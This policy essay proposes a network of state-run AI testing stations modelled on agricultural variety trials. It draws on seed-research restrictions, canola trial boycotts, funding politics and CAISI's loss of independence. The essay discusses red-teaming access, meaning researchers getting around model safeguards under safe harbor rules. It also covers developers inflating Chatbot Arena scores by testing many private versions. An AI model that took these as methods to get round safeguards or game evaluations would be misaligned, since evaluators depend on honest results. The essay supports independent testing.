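Critics told the AP that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. The AP does not describe a case of this, but since the center no longer publishes, an outsider would have little chance of finding one.

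The new arrangement can be defended. The White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AISI's budget. It also needs the prominence, because even an independent tester may have no effect if officials ignore it. Sizov also relays CNBC's observation that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant, but not the center, when it announced its Gold Eagle cybersecurity program in July.

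This defense is plausible, but it concerns only influence and resources, and a center could gain both while losing its freedom to report bad news. The White House also has its own policy to promote. In its reply to the AP, it promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI", using the president's preferred term for AI, and a damaging report on an American model would be awkward after that promise. The conflict would be smaller if a law let officials see the findings first but required the center to publish them after a fixed period, without White House permission, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

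### Legal protection and state-run stations

One traditional way to protect a federal body was to limit the president's power to dismiss its leaders. Congress did this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members the president could fire only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without claiming any of these grounds. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the firing was lawful and overturned a 1935 precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

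Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that this ruling, together with *Loper Bright*, will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent federal agencies. *Loper Bright*, decided in 2024, ended the requirement that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They conclude that Congress should have federal agencies oversee private auditors instead of relying on an agency to do the whole job itself.

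CAISI was already an ordinary division of the Commerce Department, and the administration had removed Burns two months before *Slaughter*, so the ruling didn't make the center less independent. But Congress can no longer count on making it independent by turning it into a commission like the old FTC, whose members the president couldn't fire at will. *Loper Bright* matters less to a body that only measures and publishes, but it would matter if the body claimed that a vague law let it demand a model from a developer.

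Garcia and Siegel Singh's own plan only partly avoids this problem. The president could presumably dismiss the federal officials who oversee their clearinghouse, and those officials would have some power over who may audit. Private auditors would at least keep their own staff, and could go on publishing if their contracts allowed it.

Stations run by states look safer in this respect. The president has no power to dismiss a scientist at the University of Nebraska or to order the university to withdraw a table of wheat results. Federal officials who wanted to silence a network in ten states would have to deal with ten employers, some of them in states whose leaders would be eager to resist.

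The federal government can also influence the stations through money. Besides the stations' Hatch Act funds, their universities hold many other federal grants. Officials have more discretion over these grants than over the Hatch Act money, most of which is divided by a formula set in law. Universities have also come to need outside money more. Anderson, Malone and Akridge, in *Strategies for Land-Grant Universities to Foster Public Trust*, cite figures showing that from 2008 to 2018 state funding for land-grant teaching, experiment stations and extension stayed flat while the universities' total budgets grew by 52 percent. As a share of those budgets, state funding fell by about a third, and tuition, grants, fees and gifts made up the difference.

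In 2025 the federal government interrupted more than $250 million in research funding to Cornell, New York's land-grant university, during a civil rights dispute. To get the money back, Cornell agreed in November to pay the government $30 million and to spend another $30 million on agricultural research. The dispute wasn't about test results, but officials who wanted a station to drop an embarrassing report could threaten funding for the rest of its university in the same way, and the university's president might then pressure the station.

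State politics can threaten a tester's independence just as much. In 1943 Iowa State College published a pamphlet by the economist Oswald Brownlee that recommended margarine as a wartime substitute for butter. Iowa's dairy industry protested, and the college withdrew the pamphlet and later issued a revised version. Theodore Schultz, who led the economics department and later won a Nobel Prize, left for the University of Chicago. The dairy industry mattered much more in Iowa than in most other states.

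California would be in a similar position with AI to Iowa's with dairy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there, and the state government has an interest in their profits and payrolls. A station in Iowa or Nebraska would have less to lose by publishing a bad result about one of their models, just as a California economist in 1943 could have praised margarine without upsetting Iowa's dairies.

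State-run stations would probably be harder for Washington to control than CAISI has been, but any one of them could still be pressured. Having several stations under different state governments gives better protection, but only if more than one of them runs each important test. If a network saved money by giving every hacking test to one university, anyone who wanted to suppress the results would only need to pressure that university.

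## The right to test a product without its maker's permission

Ten stations under ten state governments would be hard to silence, but they can test only the products they can get. How they get a product determines how much power its maker keeps. Under free testing, anyone may buy the product, test it and publish the results, as a consumer magazine does with cars. Under testing by agreement, the maker has to consent and can usually set conditions or withdraw. Under compulsory testing, the maker can't sell the product until an official body has tested it.

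Researchers could once test American seed without its maker's permission. That changed when companies began to sell genetically modified crops, and in 2009 a group of scientists complained to the federal government about the restrictions.

### Seed that farmers could plant but scientists could not study

Public researchers used to buy any seed, pesticide or fertilizer on the market and test it without asking the company, according to Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues (2010), in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed*. Genetically modified seed came with an agreement, set out on the bag's tag, that every buyer had to sign and that barred research. Farmers could plant the seed, but a university entomologist needed the company's legal permission to study the plants. By 2008 the ban covered much of what American farmers were growing. More than half of the country's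 corn made its own insecticide, a toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and nearly all its soybeans could survive the weedkiller glyphosate.

In February 2009, 24 corn insect scientists at public institutions in 17 states sent a statement to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that make their own insecticide. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions" about the technology, and asked the agency to make companies allow public scientists to do this research. They kept their names out of the public record because nearly all of them needed the companies' cooperation for their work.

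Scientists could ask for permission, but Sappington and colleagues, who were on the scientists' side of the dispute, report that this was slow and expensive because universities negotiated each project separately. By their account, a scientist could not be sure that the company would let a study finish or allow its publication, and had to ask again to follow up a surprising result. Comparing several companies' seed required an agreement with each company, and any of them could withdraw its product if the results began to look bad.

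The agreements also affected the advice the government received. The EPA relied on panels of outside scientists and disqualified people with ties to industry. Signing an agreement to get seed could count as such a tie, so the panels lost some of the scientists who knew the insects best.

The Scientific American editorial *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* reported that companies had also blocked the publication of some experiments because the results were unflattering, although it named no cases. It quoted a letter to the EPA in which Elson Shields, a Cornell entomologist who spoke for the 24, complained of permissions that depended on how "friendly" or "hostile" a scientist seemed.

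Pioneer, Monsanto and Syngenta replied that their contracts protected intellectual property and met their regulatory obligations, according to a press report reproduced in the Cornucopia Institute's *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*. Sappington and colleagues acknowledge that the companies also had reason to fear campaigners would seize on badly designed studies. But an EPA spokesman said the government required only that growers manage insect resistance, and that the companies had added the other restrictions themselves. Syngenta's agreement specifically barred buyers from comparing its crop with a rival's, and it's difficult to see how that protected a patent.

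### The seed industry's compromise

Press coverage of the statement led the companies into talks within four months. In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association invited company representatives and corn entomologists to Ames, Iowa, where it presented draft principles. These would let public scientists compare yields, measure how well the crops controlled pests, feed the harvest to animals and study effects on the environment. They did not cover breeding from the seed, reverse-engineering the patented traits or developing ways to detect them. Each company would sign a blanket multi-year agreement with each university, which would override the tag. Individual scientists could then do most kinds of research without asking the company.

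This was a large improvement on paper, and the permitted list included yield comparisons, the main purpose of a variety trial. But the scientists had wanted the companies to remove the research ban from the tag, and the companies refused. Antitrust law also prevented the association from making its members adopt the principles. Companies soon disagreed about what the principles allowed. Two major companies said informally that scientists could breed colonies of insects resistant to the toxin, while two others interpreted the principles as excluding this. Sappington and colleagues warned that "even one non-player" could prevent a comparison of all the products on the market.

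Researchers continued to complain that companies were reluctant to allow independent studies, according to *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops*, an article carried by Resilience. Several years later, Welsh, Glenna and colleagues surveyed entomologists in universities, government and industry who belonged to two regional research groups for *Intellectual Property, Scientific Independence, and the Efficacy and Environmental Impacts* (2015). They asked whether the agreement was adequate and whether the entomologists had faced limits on their own projects. They found that limits still existed and concluded that the public was probably missing some kinds of knowledge about the crops.

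A survey of this kind can't measure how much research the limits prevented. Entomologists who had fought the companies over access may also have been quicker to report a problem, although including industry scientists reduces that risk somewhat. Still, the result suggests that scientists could not test freely even after the compromise of 2009.

A public AI network could still copy the blanket agreement. One contract with each developer could cover every station and a list of permitted tests for several years, so stations would not need permission for each experiment. The dispute over insect colonies suggests the contract should also name someone other than the developer to decide what the list permits.

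### Canola trials that lost their entries

Most variety trials depend on companies to enter their seed, so a company that dislikes a trial can stay out of it. Canadian canola growers have lost two testing programs this way.

In 2010 growers' groups in the three Prairie provinces cancelled their joint canola variety trials after many seed companies pulled out at once. Pioneer had entered most of its products the year before. A Pioneer manager argued that the trials' small plots didn't show clear differences between varieties or match results from whole fields, according to the Manitoba Co-operator's *Independent canola variety trials cancelled* (2010). Monsanto, which had entered one product line, also criticized the plots. Others in the industry answered that large fields have more uneven ground, and that companies don't run their own trials to a common standard.

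The companies' complaint may have had some merit, and the growers acted on it. They started a new program, which ran from 2011 to 2022 and added audited field-scale tests to the small plots, according to Farmtario's *Prairie-wide canola variety trial program ending* (2022). The growers ended this program themselves. Alberta's growers' commission explained that it was "not fully meeting the needs of our growers", according to *Prairie Canola Performance Trials Discontinued* (2022).

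The Manitoba Canola Growers Association then set up its own trials. They began in 2024, a year late, because seed companies had shown little enthusiasm. Bento's poster *Two Years In Review* (2025) reports that the results were the association's most-viewed publication that year, and describes the cost of entry as low. On March 27, 2026, the association cancelled the coming season's trials, a year before the program was due to end. Its *Manitoba Canola Growers Cancel 2026 Canola Variety Trials* (2026) explains that companies had to agree before it could test a variety and publish the result, and that too few did. BASF, BrettYoung, Canterra, Maizex and Winfield United had taken part in the trials.

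A comparison can fail even when it includes the most popular products. The Manitoba Co-operator's *Manitoba canola variety trials axed* reports that the 2025 trials included the province's two most popular varieties, which together covered about 54 percent of its insured canola land, but only four of the top ten. A farmer already growing the market leader could not learn whether most of its main rivals were better, which is the reason to read a trial. Amy Delaquis, who manages research for the association, said the trials had too few varieties for farmers to make good decisions from the data. She referred farmers to North Dakota State University's trials instead.

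The Manitoba case suggests that seed companies sometimes have little interest in comparing their products with their rivals'. Delaquis said most seed companies get data from their own field programs. A company with good private data may gain little from a public comparison that it could lose, and a large AI developer is in much the same position.

### Choosing where to compete

A company that does enter may still try to choose favorable conditions. Li looked for signs of this in the University of Illinois's soybean trials from 2000 to 2015. Companies chose one or more regions of the state for each variety and paid a fee for each site in those regions ($90 in 2015).

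Li used a conditional logit model, which estimates how each feature of a region changes the odds that a company will choose it. A variety's maturity group, which reflects the latitude where it grows best, had a strong effect. Past yields, rainfall, temperature and the fee had no detectable effect. The only other regional feature that mattered was the share of farmland planted with soybeans. From 2000 to 2007, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 17 percent lower odds that a company would choose the region. Li suggests that companies saw more room to win customers where farmers grew fewer soybeans. The effect disappeared from 2008 to 2015.

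There is little sign that companies sought out high-yielding sites, at least among the regions on offer. But the study covers only varieties that companies entered, and that number fell from about 750 in 2000 to 349 in 2015. Mergers explain part of the fall, because large companies bought several of the regional firms that had supplied most of the entries.

Companies could also use a private service called FIRST, which tests seed across 15 states for a fee. In 2015 Syngenta entered its soybeans only there. Li doubts that FIRST took much of the university's business in Illinois, and thinks some companies may have given up on outside testing. But FIRST publishes yields only for the best performers, so companies avoid the embarrassment of having a poor result published.

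### Tests that a variety must pass

Official trials in Europe give companies less choice, because a company that refuses to take part cannot register its new variety. *Genotypic and environmental variability of yield from seven different crops* (Zorić, Gunjača and Šimić, 2017) describes the system in Croatia, where a new variety needs official registration and tests of its "value for cultivation and use" are an essential part of the process. The tests take two to three years and cover many locations.

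Canada has a similar system alongside its voluntary trials. An industry committee advises the Canadian Food Inspection Agency on which canola varieties to register. The committee continued its work when the growers ended the Prairie-wide trials in 2022, according to Farmtario. Seed companies needed registration more than a public ranking.

Compulsory testing solves the problem of missing entries but creates others. A wait of two or three years would be too long for a frontier model, so AI testers would have to finish in weeks. Officials also have to set a pass mark, which a variety trial doesn't need if it only publishes a table. Setting one gives the government more power over the product and developers more reason to lobby the tester.

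The Scientific American editorial proposed a milder rule, urging the EPA to approve new seed for sale only if independent researchers had unrestricted access to products already on the market. Companies would have lost the power to forbid tests, but they would not have had to wait for the results before selling. A similar rule for AI would let a developer release a model whenever it liked, as long as it let public stations buy and test the model afterwards.

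### Terms of use for AI models

AI developers have also used contracts to restrict what their customers may study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reviewed the policies of seven companies. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work, such as getting around a model's safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to stop criminals, but the terms applied equally to researchers, who could lose their accounts or be sued.

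Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was studying whether its image generator copied existing work. The company gave no warning or explanation, and the lost subscriptions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

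It is hard to tell how common such suspensions were. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with colleagues and admitted that their sample was imperfect. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But even a rarely enforced rule can discourage people, especially if they need the same account for all their other research. Some researchers chose milder subjects to avoid trouble. Many preferred to work on models such as Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and attack on their own machines without risking an account.

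The paper proposed two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, such as keeping a flaw secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would agree not to suspend these researchers' accounts and to let them appeal mistaken suspensions. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's existing policies, which covered traditional security research, left that judgment to the company alone.

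They also suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies decide which researchers get protected access. The University of Michigan already did something similar for research on Meta's social media data. A public testing network could easily take on this role because it would employ the researchers and could answer for their conduct.

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets companies sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted material. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that the Librarian of Congress's October 2024 ruling reduced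 the legal risk but did not grant the protection they wanted. Some common testing methods probably don't break that law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, but others might, and anti-hacking law could still apply.

Later proposals asked for more. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper supported by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, called for legal protection and a shared system for reporting flaws. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists asked Congress to act. A network could rely more on a statute than on a company's promise, which the developer could withdraw after a bad report.

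### What a paying customer can and can't find out

Many useful tests need only an ordinary account. A station could compare how accurately several models summarize medical notes, or how often they invent legal cases. Outside researchers have also found serious weaknesses in safeguards through such accounts. Longpre and colleagues cite one that appeared when users wrote in languages with little training data.

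But a customer sees only the finished service. Suppose the service refuses to explain how to make a poison. The model may have declined, a separate filter may have blocked the question, or the website may have cut off the answer. An outsider often can't tell which. The difference matters because someone who steals the model, or gets access to it without the filter, may face no obstacle.

To go further, researchers may need the version of the model before its safety training, or the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. They also need the model to stay the same throughout the study. If a developer updated its model after five of a network's ten stations had finished, the stations would have tested two products under one name.

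Developers can grant this deeper access under voluntary agreements, as four of them did when they showed METR their internal models' reasoning. Testers can then find things that no customer could, including dangers in a model that is not yet for sale. But the developer decides who gets access and can end it, which is the same problem the corn scientists described.

A network that used both public and deeper access would need to keep the two legally separate. Otherwise a developer could threaten to end the deeper access whenever a station published an unwelcome comparison of its products.

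### Picking the best of many scores

A developer that does take part can enter many versions of a model and let the public see only one result. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model before releasing one. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of versions they abandoned. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

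Repeated entry can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score equals the model's true quality plus some random error, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. If the standard deviation of the error is *s* points, the best of several identical entries will on average be too high by:

- about 0.6 × *s* for 2 entries
- about 1.5 × *s* for 10 entries
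- about 2 × *s* for 27 entries

To test this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If that is a 95 percent margin, *s* is about 10, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

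Arena, the organization that runs the site, disputed much of the paper. It pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit noise by choosing its best result. Arena's better answer was that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so a lucky start fades. It estimated that the advantage from choosing the best result is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and falls to zero as new votes arrive.

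Singh and colleagues' own simulations gave larger but inconsistent gains, about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had simply chosen. The simulations are therefore good evidence that there is a gain, but poor evidence of its size.

New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Arena argued that it is good to help companies find their best model. Customers may well benefit, but the winning version is the one Arena's voters liked best, which may not be the most accurate or the safest.

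The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only certain companies knew they could run them. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Arena also rejected a figure of 8.8 percent for open-source models, saying that open models made up 40.9 percent. This dispute seems to be about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open models separately from those whose developers publish only the weights, and the two groups' shares of the data add up to 38.6 percent.

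The programmer Simon Willison criticized Arena's first, shorter replies for missing the main point. He argued that hiding the abandoned scores encourages companies to game the system and denies the public useful information about how well those companies build models. In its fuller reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. This addresses scores raised by luck, but Arena still hides the abandoned scores.

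Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. A public network might find the first rule too strict, because AI developers could withhold unreleased models if every failure became public. The network could instead publish the number of versions each developer had tested, and then test the released model again from the beginning.

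The testing network should also buy that model as an ordinary customer. Singh and colleagues noted that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the company sold. Seed trials have a similar weakness when companies supply their own seed, because they could send an unusually good batch.

### A boycott by one large developer

When companies stayed out of the canola trials, their varieties were missing from the comparison. An AI testing network with no legal power would face the same problem if one of the largest developers refused to cooperate. It could avoid this by testing any model on sale, whether or not the developer had entered it. METR has done this with models it could download, but the network would need accounts to test other models, and the developers could suspend those accounts.

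A company that sells a model to millions of people might hesitate to ban a state university from testing it, because it would have to explain why. The seed companies made concessions in 2009 after only a few months of bad publicity. But they granted only part of what the scientists wanted, so a network shouldn't rely on embarrassment alone. If a law protected its right to buy models, test them and publish the results, the network could probably keep advising buyers through a boycott.

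A boycott would do much more damage to testing before release, because a station would have no product to buy. The missing model might also be the most dangerous one. The University of Illinois could carry on without Syngenta's soybeans because 21 other companies still entered varieties in 2018. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the loss of one would leave a much larger gap.

Other developers might then leave too, because those that stayed would have to reveal their models' faults while a competitor kept its own private. The Prairie trials collapsed in 2010 when many companies left together. The federal government can discourage departures with threats such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026. A group of universities can't make such threats, so it would need either a law requiring access before release or a federal partner willing to insist on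 it.

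## Keeping public testing funded

A station with a legal right to test every model still needs money each year to pay its staff. American agricultural experiment stations and their variety trials depend on five kinds of funding, and each can shrink for its own reasons.

### Where the money comes from

Formula funding is public money divided among the stations by a rule written in law, so they don't have to compete for it project by project. The rule sets each station's share but not the total. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2022) explains that Congress has to appropriate the money every year. A station can lose money because other states' farm populations have grown faster, or because Congress has appropriated less overall.

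To qualify for federal money, a station must find matching funds from non-federal sources, often a state or county. These funds tend to rise with the federal payment. They fall when the state is short of money, and may also fall when the federal payment does, because the state then gains less by matching it.

Competitive grants go to the projects reviewers like best. In the Agriculture and Food Research Initiative, a large federal program, awards covered 19 percent of the money applicants requested in fiscal 2022 and 2023. More than 70 percent of the applications that reviewers recommended went unfunded, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Public Agricultural Research Is Drifting Away From Farm Productivity*. A variety trial would probably do badly in competition for these grants, because growing wheat under the same rules for the tenth year doesn't look like new research, even though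 it is useful to farmers.

Income from entry fees depends on how many seed companies there are, how many varieties they sell and how much they want outside test results.

The last source of funding is a levy, which American growers call a checkoff. Growers pay a small charge when they sell their crop, and a growers' organization decides how to spend the proceeds. The levy raises less when crop prices fall or harvests are bad, and a trial can also lose its share if the organization prefers another project.

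### The Hatch Act in Congress

The Hatch Act's formula starts from the amounts that states received in fiscal 1955. In its budget notes for 2027, the Department of Agriculture, or USDA, explains how it must divide everything above that level:

- 3 percent pays for administration.
- 20 percent goes to the states in equal parts.
- At least 52 percent goes to the states by population, half of it according to rural population and half according to farm population.
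- At least 25 percent pays for research that involves several states.

Each state institution must match its Hatch money dollar for dollar from non-federal sources. The District of Columbia and most of the territories must match only half, and the secretary of agriculture can waive that requirement. Stations may carry unspent money into the following year, which helps them when Congress is late with a budget.

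Congress often passes budgets late. Fiscal 2026 began on October 1, 2025, but Congress did not pass the year's agriculture budget until November 12 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It kept Hatch Act funding at the previous year's $265 million (American Society of Animal Science [ASAS], 2025).

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to provide no Hatch Act funding for 2027. It complained that universities spent the formula money on too many "pet projects", such as research on environmental justice and the needs of transgender people. The Breakthrough Institute, which favors more research on farm productivity, agrees that federal research money is misallocated but thinks this cut would make the problem worse. It estimates that about 60 percent of Hatch money supports work on productivity, compared with about half of the competitive initiative's money.

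The White House requested a much smaller cut to that competitive initiative, from $435 million to $419 million. Southern Illinois University's *FY27 Appropriations* (2026) reproduces a table by the national association of land-grant universities that lists both requests. The association had asked for $300 million in Hatch money. A formula spares stations from competing with each other, but it also puts their money in one budget line that a president can propose to delete.

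The House of Representatives rejected the proposal. On April 30 its appropriations committee voted 35 to 25 for an agriculture bill that kept formula programs level, according to ECOP Monday Minute (2026), a newsletter for extension leaders. The Indigenous Food and Agriculture Initiative's *FY27 House Committee Mark Ag* (2026) lists the committee's figure for the Hatch Act as $265 million. The full House passed the bill on June 4 by 213 votes to 210, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *House Passes H.R. 8646* (2026). The vote covered the whole agriculture budget, so the narrow margin doesn't show how many members wanted to abolish Hatch funding.

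The Senate moved more slowly. ASAS (2026) reported that the Senate's appropriations committee postponed a June 25 meeting to consider an agriculture bill. In August senators announced a bipartisan deal on a stopgap, a temporary law that keeps the government running when the regular budget is late. The committee released the text of its agriculture bill on November 10, almost six weeks into the new fiscal year. Two days later the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five more bills and described the 2027 budget as still unfinished. Congress had therefore not set final Hatch Act funding for 2027 by mid-November.

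Even a final figure might not be completely safe. Senator Patty Murray regretted that the August deal did not restrict "pocket rescissions", according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has to decide.

### A budget that survives but buys less

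Congress has largely maintained Hatch funding for years, but the increases have not kept up with inflation, according to the Breakthrough Institute. The effect is small in any one year, but it accumulates. If prices rose by 3 percent a year and the appropriation stayed at $265 million, after ten years it would buy what $197 million buys today, about a quarter less.

The University of Tennessee Institute of Agriculture's *United States Department of Agriculture Federal Capacity Program Funding* reports that the combined value of five formula programs, including the Hatch Act and the Smith-Lever Act, fell by 13 percent after inflation over the decade to fiscal 2025. Total public spending on agricultural research has fallen by about a third in real terms since its peak in the early 2000s, according to the Breakthrough Institute. That total covers much more than Hatch money, so it doesn't show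 that Hatch funding has fallen by a third.

When a station loses funding slowly like this, it mostly loses staff. The Tennessee report describes a 2024 survey, with 175 responses from 95 universities, in which 67 percent of the formula money went to personnel. Salaries have to rise over time, so a station with a flat budget eventually leaves a job empty when someone retires. The field crew may still plant and harvest every plot while nobody is left to check the data carefully.

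In the same survey, about 46 percent of respondents chose stability as the main advantage of formula money over grants and contracts, and 28 percent chose its power to attract state and county money. The universities' association commissioned the survey, and the respondents work for institutions that receive the money, so they had good reason to praise it. But the Breakthrough Institute also cites a comparative assessment in which Hatch funding raised farm productivity more than competitive funding did. The institute suggests that universities invest in field sites and long experiments when they can count on the money. A testing program also needs reliable funding, since farmers want several years of data on a variety.

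Stable funding for a station doesn't guarantee stable funding for its tests. The stations devoted about two-thirds of their research to farm production in the 1970s and 1980s, but devote only about half today, and have moved into subjects such as nutrition, economics and environmental protection. A university that received formula funding for AI testing could similarly shift towards more fashionable AI research unless the law specified what the money was for.

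### Trials that depend on entry fees

Some variety trials must fund themselves. The University of Missouri's program does so through company entry fees, according to the Independent Ag Network's *Sorghum Testing Well Despite Lack of Investment* (2025). The program's coordinator, Mark Wieberg, said it cannot cover its costs when it gets too few entries. Fewer seed companies took part in 2025 because their own budgets were tight.

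Wieberg also said that sorghum was probably the crop farmers asked about most. Yet the program tested only ten sorghum varieties, at four locations, because seed companies invest less in sorghum than in corn or soybeans. So a program funded by fees can test what companies want to sell more thoroughly than what farmers want to know about. AI developers might likewise pay for tests of a model's programming skills but be less willing to pay for tests of whether it helps criminals.

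North Dakota State University publishes its testing prices. In 2026 it charged companies $300 for each variety in each environment at each location, counting irrigated and dry land as separate environments (NDSU 2026). A company that entered one soybean variety at one location for each of the five research centers on the university's list, and on both kinds of land at Williston, would have paid $1,800 for six trials. This is little for a large seed company but could add up for a small one with 20 varieties. Some tests weren't offered at all. For example, the Hettinger center ran no corn trial in 2026.

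These fees bring in modest amounts. If Missouri had charged North Dakota's price for its sorghum trial, it would have collected $12,000 for ten varieties at four locations. That would have had to pay for seeding, weeding, harvesting and analysis at all four.

The University of Illinois funds its soybean trials with entry fees and checkoff levy money from the Illinois Soybean Association. Some of the levy money bought equipment that measures protein and oil during the harvest. Field Advisor, the association's agronomy site, reports that the program still cut its soybean sites from 12 to 8 in 2023, partly because entries had dropped. Darin Joos, the agronomist who had run the trials since the 1990s, had also noticed that seed companies were less interested in outside testing. Farmers said in a survey that they wanted to keep the trials, but most of them don't pay an entry fee. Purdue University,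 in neighboring Indiana, has discontinued its variety trials.

Mergers among seed companies can start this kind of decline. If two companies each enter ten varieties at 12 sites, at $300 per variety per site, they pay $72,000 together. If they then merge, drop the varieties that overlap and enter only 12 varieties at each site, the program earns $43,200. It has fewer plots to plant, but it still needs a field at every site and has to haul the planter and the combine there. It could raise the fee, which may put off other companies. Or it could close some sites, which saves money but makes the results less useful to farmers nearby and to the companies that sell there. Either choice may reduce entries further the following year.

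The Illinois record fits this pattern, but it doesn't prove that mergers were the main cause. Li blamed mergers for part of the fall in entries up to 2015, and Joos only speculated that further consolidation would reduce entries again. Companies that have lost interest in public trials would enter fewer varieties even without a merger, as the cancelled trials in Manitoba suggest.

### Government money for AI testing

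CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AISI's, though it is responsible for testing the products of a much larger AI industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI may want more competent tests, or it may prefer a federal tester it already knows to a new one.

The center's purpose has changed even faster than its leadership. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) writes that the administration "dismantled and repurposed" the AI Safety Institute in less than two years. "Dismantled" seems too strong, because the center still tests models. The center still has its budget line, but it has stopped publishing its reports, so the public no longer gets the service it was paying for.

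Universities are not automatically safer hosts. Wallsten cites Oxford, which closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. He proposes an independent research institute with an irrevocable endowment, a fund that the donors can't take back. The investment income would cover the institute's expenses, so neither a donor nor a minister could threaten its budget. It would have about 14 resident scholars and cost about $12 million a year. If it spent 4 percent of its endowment annually, it would need $300 million to start.

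Wallsten's scholars would study the companies and governments that shape AI rather than test models, but his estimate is still a useful warning about how much specialists cost. It comes to about $860,000 a year per scholar, including the institute's other expenses.

### An illustrative budget for ten stations

The budget below is a rough estimate of what a network of ten stations might cost. Every input is an assumption, chosen as a round number so that readers can easily substitute their own.

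| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Station staff | 10 stations × 12 people × $300,000 | $36.0 million |
| Computing | 10 stations × $1 million | $10.0 million |
| Model use | 10 stations × 12 models × 200 tasks × 10 attempts × $20 | $4.8 million |
| Coordination | 15 people × $300,000 | $4.5 million |
| Total | | $55.3 million |

The $300,000 per person covers salary, benefits and a desk. The 12 people at each station would write the tasks, run the tests, check the scores and look after the computers. The computing line covers machines to run the test environments and any models whose weights the developers publish. The model use line covers access to the other models, which the stations would buy from developers at ordinary prices. Every station would test each of 12 new models a year on 200 tasks of its own, with ten attempts at each task. The 15 people in the coordinating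 office would agree on methods with the stations and publish the combined results.

The budget leaves out the cost of setting up the stations and of any building secure enough for classified work. It also includes nothing for overhead, the general running costs universities usually add to a research grant. Universities accept Hatch money on those terms, but they might want overhead for a new program.

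The average cost of $20 per attempt is the least certain figure. A model that answers a medical question may use a few cents' worth of computing, while an agent that spends a day trying to break into a network can use far more than $20. If the average were $200, spending on model use would rise to $48 million and the total to $98.5 million. The stations could run fewer attempts, but their scores would be less certain.

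Staff costs could also be much higher, because a station would compete with AI developers for the same people. At $600,000 a person and $20 an attempt, the total would be $95.8 million. Raising the cost per attempt to $200 would bring it to $139 million.

The basic version of the network would cost five and a half times as much as CAISI and about 70 percent as much as the UK AISI. Its cost would equal 21 percent of the Hatch appropriation, and the most expensive version's about 52 percent. The federal government could afford such a network if Congress wanted one.

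For a single university, though, AI testing looks expensive. Each station in the basic version costs $5.1 million a year, roughly what the average state receives under the Hatch Act for all its agricultural research. Joos ran the Illinois variety trials with one full-time person and some part-time help. An AI station would need a dozen specialists and would have to replace its test tasks as models learned to solve them, whereas researchers can measure yield on the same wheat plot for a century.

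Entry fees could not easily cover these costs. With 12 models a year, the network would have to charge about $4.6 million for each one. Large developers could pay this, but they would become the network's main funders, which would give them influence over it, as it does over private auditors. There are also very few large developers. If six paid equal shares and one withdrew, the network would lose $9.2 million, more than the full cost of a station. That loss would be sudden, whereas the Illinois trials lost entries over many years and had time to adjust.

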